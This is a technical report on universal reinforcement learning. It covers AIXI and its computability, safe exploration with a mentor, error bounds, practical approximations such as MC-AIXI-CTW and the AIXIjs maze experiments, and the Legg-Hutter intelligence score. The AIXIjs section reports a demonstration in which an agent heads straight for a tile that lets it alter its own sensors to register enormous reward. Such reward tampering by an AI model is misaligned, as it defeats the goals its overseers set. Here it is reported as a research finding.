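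Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with trap squares that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The theorem does not guarantee Mentee's safety. Mentee explores safely, but a Bayes-optimal action based on a wrong forecast can still lead it into a trap. In the lever example, Mentee pulls the right lever if it gives heaven a probability above 0.9, even if the mentor always pulls left. The guarantee would still hold in hell, because the theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's position and would also earn nothing there.

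*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) closes this loophole by comparing the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state and then act independently. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret keeps growing. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps, in environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states.

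The algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar situations, so it needs a way to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues assume a measure of distance between states, and that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to nearby states. They also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which the general theory of universal agents does not. Their bound on regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in an n-dimensional state space. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 10^4 steps in one dimension and 10^22 in ten.

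The mentor also limits what such an agent can achieve. If the mentor never pulls the right lever, an agent that matches the mentor has no regret by this measure, even if the lever leads to heaven. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for finitely many states and hypotheses. Kosoy's agent obtains asymptotically optimal reward with a suboptimal mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one.

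Some restriction on the mentor is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Asking can become rare only if the mentor's policy comes from a class that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain from risky choices. Its algorithm achieves sublinear regret for a fixed distribution of inputs, but only in bandit problems, where actions do not affect later situations.

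### Error bounds with numbers in them

For a finite class of environments, there are bounds on the number of bad steps that contain no unknown settling time. The simplest comes from *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* and applies to N deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most, follows the best policy for it, and discards it as soon as a percept contradicts it. The gap then exceeds ε on at most

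N · ln(ε(1 − γ))/(γ − 1)

steps. While no contradiction occurs, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts, and these are at least as high as the best achievable in the true one. Bad steps can therefore occur only within one effective horizon before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes an environment, so there are fewer than N of them.

With N = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 92,103 steps. Value here is the discounted sum of rewards, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the maximum. If value is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 is an error of 1% of the maximum, and the bound falls to 46,052 steps.

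When environments are random, a single percept seldom rules one out. The optimistic agent instead discards an environment once the history's probability under that environment is less than z times its probability under the best-fitting one. For this version, Sunehag and Hutter prove only convergence, with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1).

MERL, the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, does have a finite bound for N random environments. Each time it explores, it follows one policy for

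d = (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(8/((1 − γ)ε))

steps, which is 1,129 steps for the same γ and ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²(N/(δε(1 − γ))).

With the paper's constants and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 steps, or some 800 billion years at a thousand steps per second. The printed theorem has 2^16 where its proof yields 2^20, and correcting this raises the bound to about 3.9 × 10^23 steps.

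Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ), so no other algorithm can do much better on every class of N environments. Their example has N actions, and in each environment a different action is more likely than the others, by ε(1 − γ), to lead to a good outcome. With the values above, the difference is one in 10,000. Detecting it takes around 10^8 trials per action, and each trial lasts about 100 steps. For 100 actions, the total is about 10^12 steps, not counting the factor ln(1/δ).

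| Bound for N = 100, γ = 0.99 and, where it applies, δ = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 when the maximum value is 100 | ε = 0.01 when the maximum value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic agent, deterministic environments | 92,103 | 46,052 |
| MERL, constants as printed | 2.6 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| MERL, constants from the proof | 3.9 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^18 |
| Lower bound for random environments, without its constant | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^8 |

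These figures describe the worst class of 100 environments, and many classes are much easier. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, build environments out of "laws", each of which predicts only part of what happens. Their error bounds grow with the number of laws instead of the number of environments. If a machine has 20 parts and each part follows one of two possible laws, there are 40 laws but more than a million environments.

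### From finite to compact classes

MERL's bound extends to compact infinite classes of environments. Here, the distance between two environments is the largest difference between a policy's values in them, over all policies and histories. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL has the same bound at accuracy 2ε.

For example, a lever that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability p could be any of infinitely many environments, one for each value of p. The distance between two of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is their difference in p, so 50 balls of radius 0.01 cover them all. Two such levers need 2,500 balls, and ten need about 10^17. Since regret for k levers grows only as √(km), the general bound greatly overstates the difficulty here. Lattimore and colleagues note a similar gap for Markov decision processes, where the general bound grows exponentially with the number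 of states although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

Compactness is sufficient but not necessary. If one lever always gives a reward of 1, an agent that always pulls it makes no errors, no matter how much the other lever's behaviour varies across an infinite class of environments.

### An error count can reward self-destruction

Error bounds, like the limit criteria, overlook the lasting loss from a trap because they compare the agent's performance with the best it can achieve from its current position. In the heaven-and-hell example, the optimistic agent pulls the right lever at step 1, since heaven offers more than 0.9. If the lever leads to hell, this counts as one error, and every later step counts as optimal. An agent facing a difficult learning problem could therefore keep its error count low by entering a trap before it has learned anything.

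Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a failure of the criterion, not of MERL, which does not seek out traps for this purpose. Sunehag and Hutter likewise warn that aiming only for the best sample complexity can be a very bad idea. They suggest an agent could first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then choose optimistically among the rest. In the lever example, this agent would stay with the left lever and earn 0.9 per step.

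This filter works only if the class of environments is small enough to leave some actions available. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, it excludes both actions. In the class of all computable environments, it excludes every action at every step, because for each action, some environment fits the history so far and gives zero reward forever after that action.

### Why no bound covers all computable environments

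A uniform bound can fail even without traps. Suppose the agent must guess the next bit of a hidden sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. An agent that guesses wrong misses that reward, but the mistake has no later effect. The hidden sequence consists of n arbitrary bits followed by zeros, which gives 2^n environments, all computable.

If we choose one of these 2^n environments at random, no policy can expect more than 1/2 per step during the first n steps, while the best policy for the true sequence earns 1. The average gap is therefore about 1/2, except near the end of this period. Since no gap is larger than 1, each of the earlier steps has a gap above 0.01 with probability nearly 1/2 or more. For any proposed bound Λ on the number of steps with such a gap, a large enough n makes the number exceed Λ with probability close to 1/2. The bound must then fail at the usual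 confidence levels in at least one of the environments, whether or not the agent randomizes its actions.

Each of these environments is learnable on its own, because the arbitrary bits eventually run out. The number of errors depends on how much information the sequence contains, just as the earlier bounds on forecast errors depend on the prior weight of the true environment. The class has no uniform bound on errors because its environments can be arbitrarily complex.

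Recent finite-time results all restrict the class of environments. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers nonlinear systems that never restart. When the system has p unknown parameters and the control input has d dimensions, regret over T steps grows as √(dTp). With one input and a million parameters, average regret per step would fall to 0.1 after about 10^8 steps if the constant factor were 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports matching upper and lower bounds for Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps. Those bounds assume the learner can request a sample from any state and action, so no mistake can trap it.

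*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the agent's class of models contain a complete model of the true environment. Each model in the class assigns an action a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution, so it can leave part of the environment unspecified. In a rich environment, such a partial model may be much easier to learn than a full one.

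## How close can an agent with finite computing come?

The bounds in the previous section cover an agent's mistakes but not the computing it needs to choose each action, which for AIXI is infinite. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on an action nearly as good as AIXI's, even with an infinite horizon. But a real agent has to act at some point, and no program can determine in general when the guesses have settled. The agents people have built look only a few steps ahead, use a narrow class of models, and search a small sample of the possible plans.

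### Guesses that settle without a signal

A function is limit computable if some program, given an input, produces an endless series of guesses that converges to the function's value. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever halts. A second program can run the given one, guessing "no" after every step and switching permanently to "yes" if that program halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct. But no computable rule can determine how long to wait before trusting a "no", because such a rule would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

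Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it. Some questions are not limit computable. For instance, no program's guesses always converge to the right answer about whether a given program halts on every input. Logicians rank such problems in levels, with computable functions at level 1 and limit-computable functions at level 2. Level 3 contains what a program could compute in the limit if it had a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. Level 4 requires a stronger oracle that can also tell whether programs using the first oracle halt.

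AIXI's forecasts are at level 2. A program can approach the mixture's probability for a series of percepts from below by running all candidate environments in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ whenever one of length ℓ produces those percepts. The forecast for the next percept is a ratio of two such probabilities, so estimates of it can rise or fall. If the numerator is estimated at 0.02 and the denominator at 0.04, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 if the denominator's estimate rises to 0.05, then climbs to 0.6 if the numerator's rises to 0.03. Both estimates converge to positive numbers, so the ratio converges too.

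The program can also handle an infinite horizon by extending its look-ahead and its running time together. Rewards are never negative, so the expected discounted reward from the first m steps cannot fall as m grows, and the program's estimate of the best achievable value still converges.

### Why ties are hard, and how ε removes them

Choosing an action is harder than estimating its value. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5. The program's estimates might be 0.49 and 0.48, then 0.495 and 0.497, then 0.499 and 0.498, and so on, so that the action with the higher estimate keeps changing forever, even though either action would do.

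Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof. In their construction, one action always leads to a reward of 1 per step. The other leads to the same reward with a probability that increases by 1/2 if a first search succeeds, by 1/4 if a second succeeds, and so on. The nth search can be for the step at which a given program halts on its nth input. The two actions then tie exactly when the program halts on every input. An agent that favours the second action in ties will therefore choose it only if the program halts on every input. No limit computable policy can decide this for every program, so the agent's policy is not limit computable. The difficulty comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, because always taking the first action is optimal and needs no computing.

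The program can avoid this problem by keeping its current choice unless another action's estimate is higher by more than δ. Once all estimates are within δ/4 of their limits, every switch raises the true value by more than δ/2, so the program can switch only finitely many more times. It then settles on an action worth at most δ less than the best one.

The tolerance has to shrink at each step because small losses add up. If one lever gives a reward of 0.98, another gives 0, and γ = 0.99, a single pull of the second lever lowers value by only 0.0098. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 at every step could therefore pull the second lever forever and earn nothing. Leike and Hutter's printed proof overlooks this and uses the same tolerance at every step. Using ε/2^k at step k fixes the proof, because these tolerances add up to at most ε. Their conclusion therefore still holds that some limit-computable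 policy always has a value within ε of AIXI's under the mixture ξ, with an infinite horizon.

Limit computability is the most one can guarantee for an agent that approximates AIXI. Leike and Hutter describe a universal computer for which every policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value must solve the halting problem. After certain histories, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever. The other gives 1 per step forever if a particular program halts; if it doesn't, the environment ends. Under the mixture, the right choice is worth at least 1/8 more than the wrong one. An agent that stops computing before the program halts will choose wrongly.

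### What a finite lifetime changes

For any fixed lifetime of m steps, a computable version of AIXI trivially exists. There are only finitely many distinct policies over m steps, so some program stores the best one as a table, although nobody may know which program. *On the Computability of AIXI* therefore studies how hard it is to find the best policy when m is part of the input.

The answer depends on how one defines value in environments that may end, meaning they stop sending percepts. AIXI's class includes such environments. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets it continue without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's corrected definition counts every reward the agent receives,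 so the agent takes the 1.

| Agent | Horizon | Level that suffices for an exact version | Level that suffices to within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original value | Infinite, discounted | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, original value | Finite lifetime | 3 | 2 (limit computable) |
| AIXI, corrected value | Either | 3 | 2 (limit computable) |
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | Either | 2 (limit computable) | 1 (computable) |

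A finite lifetime lowers both levels by one with the original value but changes neither with the corrected value. The extra difficulty therefore came from the original definition of value, not from the infinite horizon itself. The last row assumes that the environment never ends and that the discount function is computable.

Leike and Hutter summarise their results by saying that AIXI is not limit computable. For AIXI's own mixture, their proof covers the original value with an infinite horizon, on a specially chosen universal computer. For the corrected value, they show that level 3 is sufficient, but their lower bound for AIXI does not rule out level 2. The stronger lower bound, from the example with ties, is for a specially built environment.

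No version of AIXI is computable on any universal computer. If one were, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 forever after its first deviation. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy, while the expected value of deviating would always be at least the environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

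### Acting before the guesses settle

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them, including random ones. It approximates BayesExp, which explores for a whole horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold ε_t. At step t, the approximation follows either a policy within 2^−t of AIXI's value or an approximately optimal exploration plan. The theorem requires ε_t to fall to zero slowly enough that H_t(ε_t)/(t·ε_t) also goes to zero. Under geometric discounting, ε_t = 1/√t works. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is 0.69 at step 1,000,000 and about 0.001 at step 10^12.

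The two results are consistent because the limit-computable policy takes an action only after unlimited computing. A real agent must act on some guess, number k(t) at step t. If a program can compute k(t), the agent is computable, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. Therefore no agent with a computable stopping rule is weakly optimal in the full class, even though more computing would eventually correct its choice at any given step.

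The environment that defeats such an agent has to run the agent's entire program, so it needs at least as much computing as the agent. A time limit on environments can therefore exclude it. A program can also list all deterministic environments that run within a stated time limit, which removes the obstacle that kept Lattimore and Hutter's burst-exploring policy from being computable.

### The cost of exact planning

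When the environment is known and computable, an agent can reach ε-optimality by looking ahead one effective horizon and working backward. With two actions and two possible percepts, each step of look-ahead multiplies the number of possible futures by four. At γ = 0.99, covering 99% of the discount weight takes 459 steps, which produces about 10^276 possible futures.

A computer that had examined 10^18 leaves per second since the Big Bang would by now have completed a tree 59 steps deep, which covers 45% of the weight. A computer a million times faster would have gone only ten steps deeper.

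Planning takes much less computation if many histories lead to the same situation. If the environment has 100 states that the agent can observe, five actions, and up to 100 possible next states after each action, working backward through states instead of histories over 459 steps takes about 459 · 100 · 5 · 100, or 23 million, multiplications. A universal agent cannot assume that its environment has this structure. Even with finitely many states, optimal planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable in general if the agent cannot observe which state it is in.

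### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl makes AIXI computable by considering only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps of computing per decision. Each program outputs an action together with an estimate of the value it will achieve under the mixture ξ if it continues to choose the actions. AIXItl could simply follow the program with the highest estimate, but a useless program could output a huge number. It therefore checks the programs first:

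1. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a maximum length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own value.
2. In every cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept on the current history, for up to t steps each. A program that does not finish gets an estimate of 0.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

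*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a computing time of t · 2^l per action. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10^36 steps, which would take a computer running 10^18 steps per second about 40 billion years. The proof search happens only once, but it takes even longer. If proofs may be up to 1,000 bits long, there are about 10^301 strings of the maximum length to check.

Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same bounds on time and length, but the comparison is between estimates of future reward. After any history, AIXItl acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the bounds that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its own expected reward. The comparison excludes programs without such a proof, however well they perform. AIXItl also uses far more than t steps per cycle, so it is not the best agent for its own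 computing budget.

Valid estimates also don't guarantee that AIXItl achieves the estimated value. Suppose program A has a long plan worth 0.9 and outputs that estimate at step 1, but outputs an estimate of 0 at step 2. This is allowed because only overestimates are forbidden. If program B then outputs an estimate of 0.1, AIXItl switches to B and abandons A's plan partway through. Adding a version of A with consistent estimates would solve this, but only if that version fits within the length limit and has a short enough proof.

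### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which runs on an ordinary computer. It uses a mixture over context trees instead of AIXI's mixture over all programs, and random sampling instead of complete look-ahead.

The agent encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts the percepts one bit at a time. A context tree sorts past moments by the bits that came just before them, starting with the most recent and working back to a maximum depth D. Each leaf stores how often a 0 or a 1 came next, and predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + 1/2)/(total + 1). After three 1s and no 0s, for example, that probability is 0.875.

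Nobody knows in advance which tree is best, so the agent mixes all of them. Let P_leaf be the probability that a node's own counts give to all the bits seen in its context. The node's mixed probability is

P = ½ · P_leaf + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch),

except at depth D, where P = P_leaf. The first half covers every tree that stops at this node, and the second covers every tree that continues. There are 677 trees of depth at most four and 458,330 of depth at most five, and the number roughly squares with each further level. Yet a new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on one path, so an update takes time proportional to D. Trees with fewer branches get more weight, much as AIXI favours short programs.

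For planning, the agent simulates futures of m steps with this model, using an algorithm called ρUCT. As Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain, ρUCT picks the action with the highest score at each simulated history h:

score(a) = (average simulated reward after a) / (m · reward range) + C · √(ln T(h)/T(ha)).

T(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, T(ha) is the number that then tried action a, and C controls how much the planner experiments. With C = 1 and 600 simulations, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of 0.25 and one tried five times gets 1.13. The planner therefore concentrates its simulations on promising plans but still tries neglected actions.

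Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The same program learned each game from experience without being told the rules, and it came close to the best possible score on most of the smaller problems. But the agent cannot represent a rule that depends on anything more than D bits in the past. It also always looks m steps ahead and weights those steps equally, so in principle it can postpone a reward forever, as in the earlier cashing-in example.

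Later work changed both parts of the design. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced raw bits with features written in logic and used the resulting agent to control simulated epidemics on large networks. Kim and Lee's AIQI, described earlier, drops planning.

### Three sources of error

A practical agent can fall short because its horizon is too short, because its model is wrong, or because its search misses the best plan. Suppose that

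- m steps of look-ahead cover all but a fraction ε of the discount weight,
- the model misjudges the m-step value of any plan by at most η, and
- the search finds a plan whose m-step value in the model is within σ of the best.

If the agent carries out this plan, its value in the true environment is within ε + 2η + σ of the optimum. The model error η counts twice because the model may underestimate the value of the best plan and overestimate the value of the one the agent chooses.

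A longer look-ahead reduces ε but lets the model's errors accumulate over more steps. Suppose the search is perfect and the model's probabilities for the next percept can be off by up to d. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the total loss is as follows.

| Look-ahead | Discount weight missed | Bound on loss, d = 0.01 | Bound on loss, d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 50 steps | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
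| 459 steps | 0.01 | over 1, so no guarantee | 0.20 |

For d = 0.01 the bound is lowest at about 50 steps, and for d = 0.001 at about 500. Looking a full effective horizon ahead is therefore worthwhile only if the model is accurate enough. These are worst cases, and model errors do less harm in many environments.

### What the AIXIjs experiments found

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues used the AIXIjs software to test several universal agents in small mazes. The standard maze was a 10-by-10 grid with one hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. Moving over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and hitting a wall gave −10. The agent could sense only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It used 600 simulations per action and looked six steps ahead, with γ = 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the effective horizon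 is usually far longer than any look-ahead they could compute.

The effect of limited search is easiest to see in an agent that starts with a correct model of the maze. In *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the software, such an agent never found the dispenser with very few simulations, and approached optimal performance as the number grew. About 400 simulations were enough for reasonable results. The planner wasted many simulations on plans such as "left, right, left, right" because it did not detect that these return the agent to the same tile. An agent that has to learn the maze needs more simulations, because its uncertainty about the maze makes the simulated futures more varied.

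The thesis also varied the planning horizon and found that performance was not very sensitive to it. This doesn't mean that looking further ahead is useless, because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon. With five actions, there are 15,625 action sequences of length six and almost ten million of length ten, so 600 simulations cover a much smaller share of the longer plans. Increasing the horizon without adding simulations therefore reduces the error from ignoring later rewards but increases the error from sampling too few plans. In these mazes, a look-ahead of two steps was also often enough, because the agent could move towards whichever nearby tile seemed most likely to hold the dispenser.

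In other environments, an agent with a short horizon does much worse. In the thesis's "chain" environment, one action gives a small reward immediately, while repeating the other action N times gives a much larger one. If an agent at the start of the chain looks fewer than N steps ahead, its simulations never reach the large reward, however many it runs.

A short horizon can make faster learning harmful. Aslanides and colleagues found that the AIXI-like agent did worse when the dispenser gave reward every time than when it gave reward at random. With a reliable dispenser, the agent could rule out a tile after a single visit, so it quickly eliminated the nearby tiles. The remaining candidates were often too far away for a six-step plan to reach.

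As in Cohen and colleagues' later tests, the six-step limit hampered Thompson sampling whenever the sampled hypothesis put the dispenser out of reach. If the hypothesis put it nearby, the agent waited there for the rest of the planning period, even though a tile with a 50% chance of holding the dispenser is more than 99% certain to be empty after four visits without a reward. A longer horizon puts more of the possible locations within reach but lengthens these waits. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis instead of all 100, so it can run more simulations in the same time. Its disadvantage shrank when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead.

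In another demonstration, one tile let the agent alter its own sensors so that it would always register an enormous reward. The agent searched for the dispenser normally at first, but only because the tile was farther than it could look ahead. Once the tile came within six steps, the agent went straight to it.

It is less clear how the choice of model class affects reward. One class assumed a known maze and a single dispenser, which gave 100 hypotheses. The other treated every tile as separately uncertain, so the agent had much more to learn and explored more. The thesis reports that the agent earned considerably less reward with the second class, while the 2017 paper reports that it earned significantly more. Both used a 10-by-10 maze, 600 simulations and a six-step horizon, so the result probably depends on details such as the layout, and neither finding supports a general rule.

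More computing would not have helped in every case. When given a dogmatic prior, under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever, the agent in the thesis stayed in its corner for the whole run and lost 1 per step. It also remains unexplained why agents that sought only surprising percepts earned more reward than the AIXI-like agent, even when the AIXI-like agent had 2,000 simulations per action. Aslanides considered a software error possible but unlikely. AIXI's optimality under its prior assumes exact planning, so it doesn't guarantee that an approximation will outperform other agents.

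### Neural approximations

Neural networks can also approximate universal prediction. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. A network's average loss on such data is lowest when its forecasts equal those of the mixture over the programs, weighted by how often each is drawn. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the network's forecasts would approach those of Solomonoff's predictor. In practice, the programs' running time and the network's size are limited. Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequences.

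These networks only predict, so using one in an agent would still require planning or some other way to choose actions. A small error at each step would also weaken the earlier guarantees. Suppose a network always gives the next percept at least 99% of the probability that the mixture ξ gives it. The bound on its total forecast error over n steps is then

ln(1/w) + 0.01005 · n,

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For the exact mixture, only the first term applies. With w = 2^−100, the first term is 69.3, and the second overtakes it after about 6,900 steps.

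The error also compounds within a single plan. Over 459 steps, the network's probability for a sequence of events could be as low as 0.99^459, or about 1%, of the mixture's probability for the same sequence.

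## Do infinite-horizon criteria matter for judging superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every kind of task. Existing approximations of AIXI fall far short of it, but AIXI could still serve as a fixed reference point for stronger systems. *From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, uses it this way. The comparison uses a score averaged over an agent's lifetime, so it does not depend on optimality in the limit. The report's working definition of superintelligence and the measures that AI developers and evaluators use are also finite.

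### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three levels of AI. Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain, which excludes systems like AlphaGo that excel at a single game. Universal AI, which they define through AIXI, is the theoretical maximum that increasingly powerful superintelligences can only approach.

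Genewein and colleagues study the theoretical maximum of intelligence because forecasts from current systems may mislead, since superintelligence could differ greatly from anything one would extrapolate. Theory instead gives an upper bound. For example, no predictor has a lower total error than Solomonoff's on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and this limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. They concede that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

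They also argue that current methods may lead toward AIXI, because training a large network to predict text approximates universal prediction, and adding search and planning would turn the predictor into a general agent. They say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that Universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

More computing power alone would close the gap very slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, which is enough for an exact planner with two actions and two possible percepts to look 16 steps further ahead, or for AIXItl to consider programs 33 bits longer. Progress therefore has to come mostly from better methods of search and learning, and AIXI's definition gives little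 guidance on finding them.

### The Legg-Hutter score is a lifetime average

The scale itself is the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the form that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν^π(start),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, about 2^−K(ν), and V_ν^π(start) is the policy's value in ν before its first action. The sum equals the policy's value under the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

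Suppose the class contains only the two lever environments from the start of the report. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6 in both. The right lever always gives 1 in the environment with prior weight 1/9 and always gives 0 in the one with weight 8/9. Over a lifetime of 100 steps, the policy that always pulls left has an expected average reward of 0.6 per step. The policy that tries the right lever once and then keeps the better one averages 1/9 · 1 + 8/9 · 0.6 · 0.99, or about 0.639.

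In the full class of environments, no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because one environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter point out that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, since reversing the rewards turns one task into the other. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2 if the prior gives each environment and its reward-reversed version equal weight.

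The truncation lemma implies that an agent's first steps almost entirely determine its score. With γ = 0.99, an agent that memorised AIXI's choices for the first 459 steps and then acted at random would still score within 0.01 of AIXI. Leike and Hutter use this argument to prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, since a finite table can hold the memorised choices, but their proof doesn't show how to find the table.

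Optimality in the limit and a high score therefore do not imply each other. AIXI has the highest score but fails all three limit criteria. An agent that acts at random for 10^12 steps and then follows a strongly optimal policy meets the strong criterion, but with γ = 0.99 its score is almost the same as a random agent's.

Legg and Hutter's original version has no explicit discount and includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's expected rewards, averaged over these environments, therefore add up to at most 1, so a finite number of steps accounts for all but ε of its score. The number of steps can differ from agent to agent, but this version isn't a limit criterion either.

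### A working definition that covers ten years

Genewein and colleagues propose a concrete threshold for superintelligence, measured over a finite period. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should finish in, say, a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

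They considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if a large group of humans can add virtually nothing to its performance. They set it aside because it could be much harder to meet, and because readers might conclude that such a system would make people obsolete, although someone would still have to decide what it should produce.

Limit optimality is neither necessary nor sufficient for success in the ten-year contest. The agent that begins with 10^12 random steps could still be acting randomly when the experts finish. A system could also win every such contest and then fail to be optimal in the limit because it stops learning the next day.

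Lattimore and Hutter anticipated this complaint in 2011. They wrote that asymptotic behaviour is mathematically convenient, but "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour". They expected formal definitions of intelligence that meet this need to be hard to find but worth the effort.

One could defend the limit criteria by counting training as part of the agent's life. A system that has learned from trillions of words is well past step 1, and its gap might already be small. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is with a network's whole training method, or between the trained network and an AIXI that has seen the same data. But the theorems for the full class give no settling time, so they can't show whether a given amount of training was enough. The defence would work only with a bound on learning time for environments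 like the real one.

### Ten bits can reverse the ranking

The Legg-Hutter score depends on the universal computer that defines the description lengths, and Leike and Hutter show that the dependence is extreme. For any AIXI, let ν be an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after the first action AIXI takes and 1 forever after any other first action. We can then build a new universal computer that first reads ten bits. If all ten are zeros, it runs the rest of the program as the old computer would. Otherwise, it runs ν.

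On the new computer, ν has a weight of at least 1023/1024, so the original AIXI scores at most 1/1024, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1023/1024. Yet, as with a simple dogmatic prior, each computer needs only a short extra program to simulate the other.

A similar construction with a dogmatic prior can bring any computable policy within ε of the highest score. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy that does nothing.

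These results also weaken the idea of a smooth scale. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a single environment with an irreversible first choice has weight 0.999, so every deterministic policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. An agent that chooses its first action at random can score anything in between, but that score reflects the odds it uses rather than its competence.

These proofs show that someone has to choose the computer, but the ones they use are deliberately contrived, so they do not show that a sensible choice gives absurd rankings. The choice matters if, for example, one agent has value 0.9 in environment A and 0.5 in environment B, while another has 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. With a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the first agent leads by 0.82 to 0.58. If the weights are swapped, the second agent leads by the same margin, and no fact about the agents determines which weights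 are right.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it, so that the data shape the prior. They also consider limiting the score to tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they mention a softer version that only gives tasks of human interest more weight. Either way, the score would resemble a very broad benchmark, and its designers would decide which tasks matter.

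Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. The Legg-Hutter score would have equal units of expected reward once someone chose a reference computer, but a different computer would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

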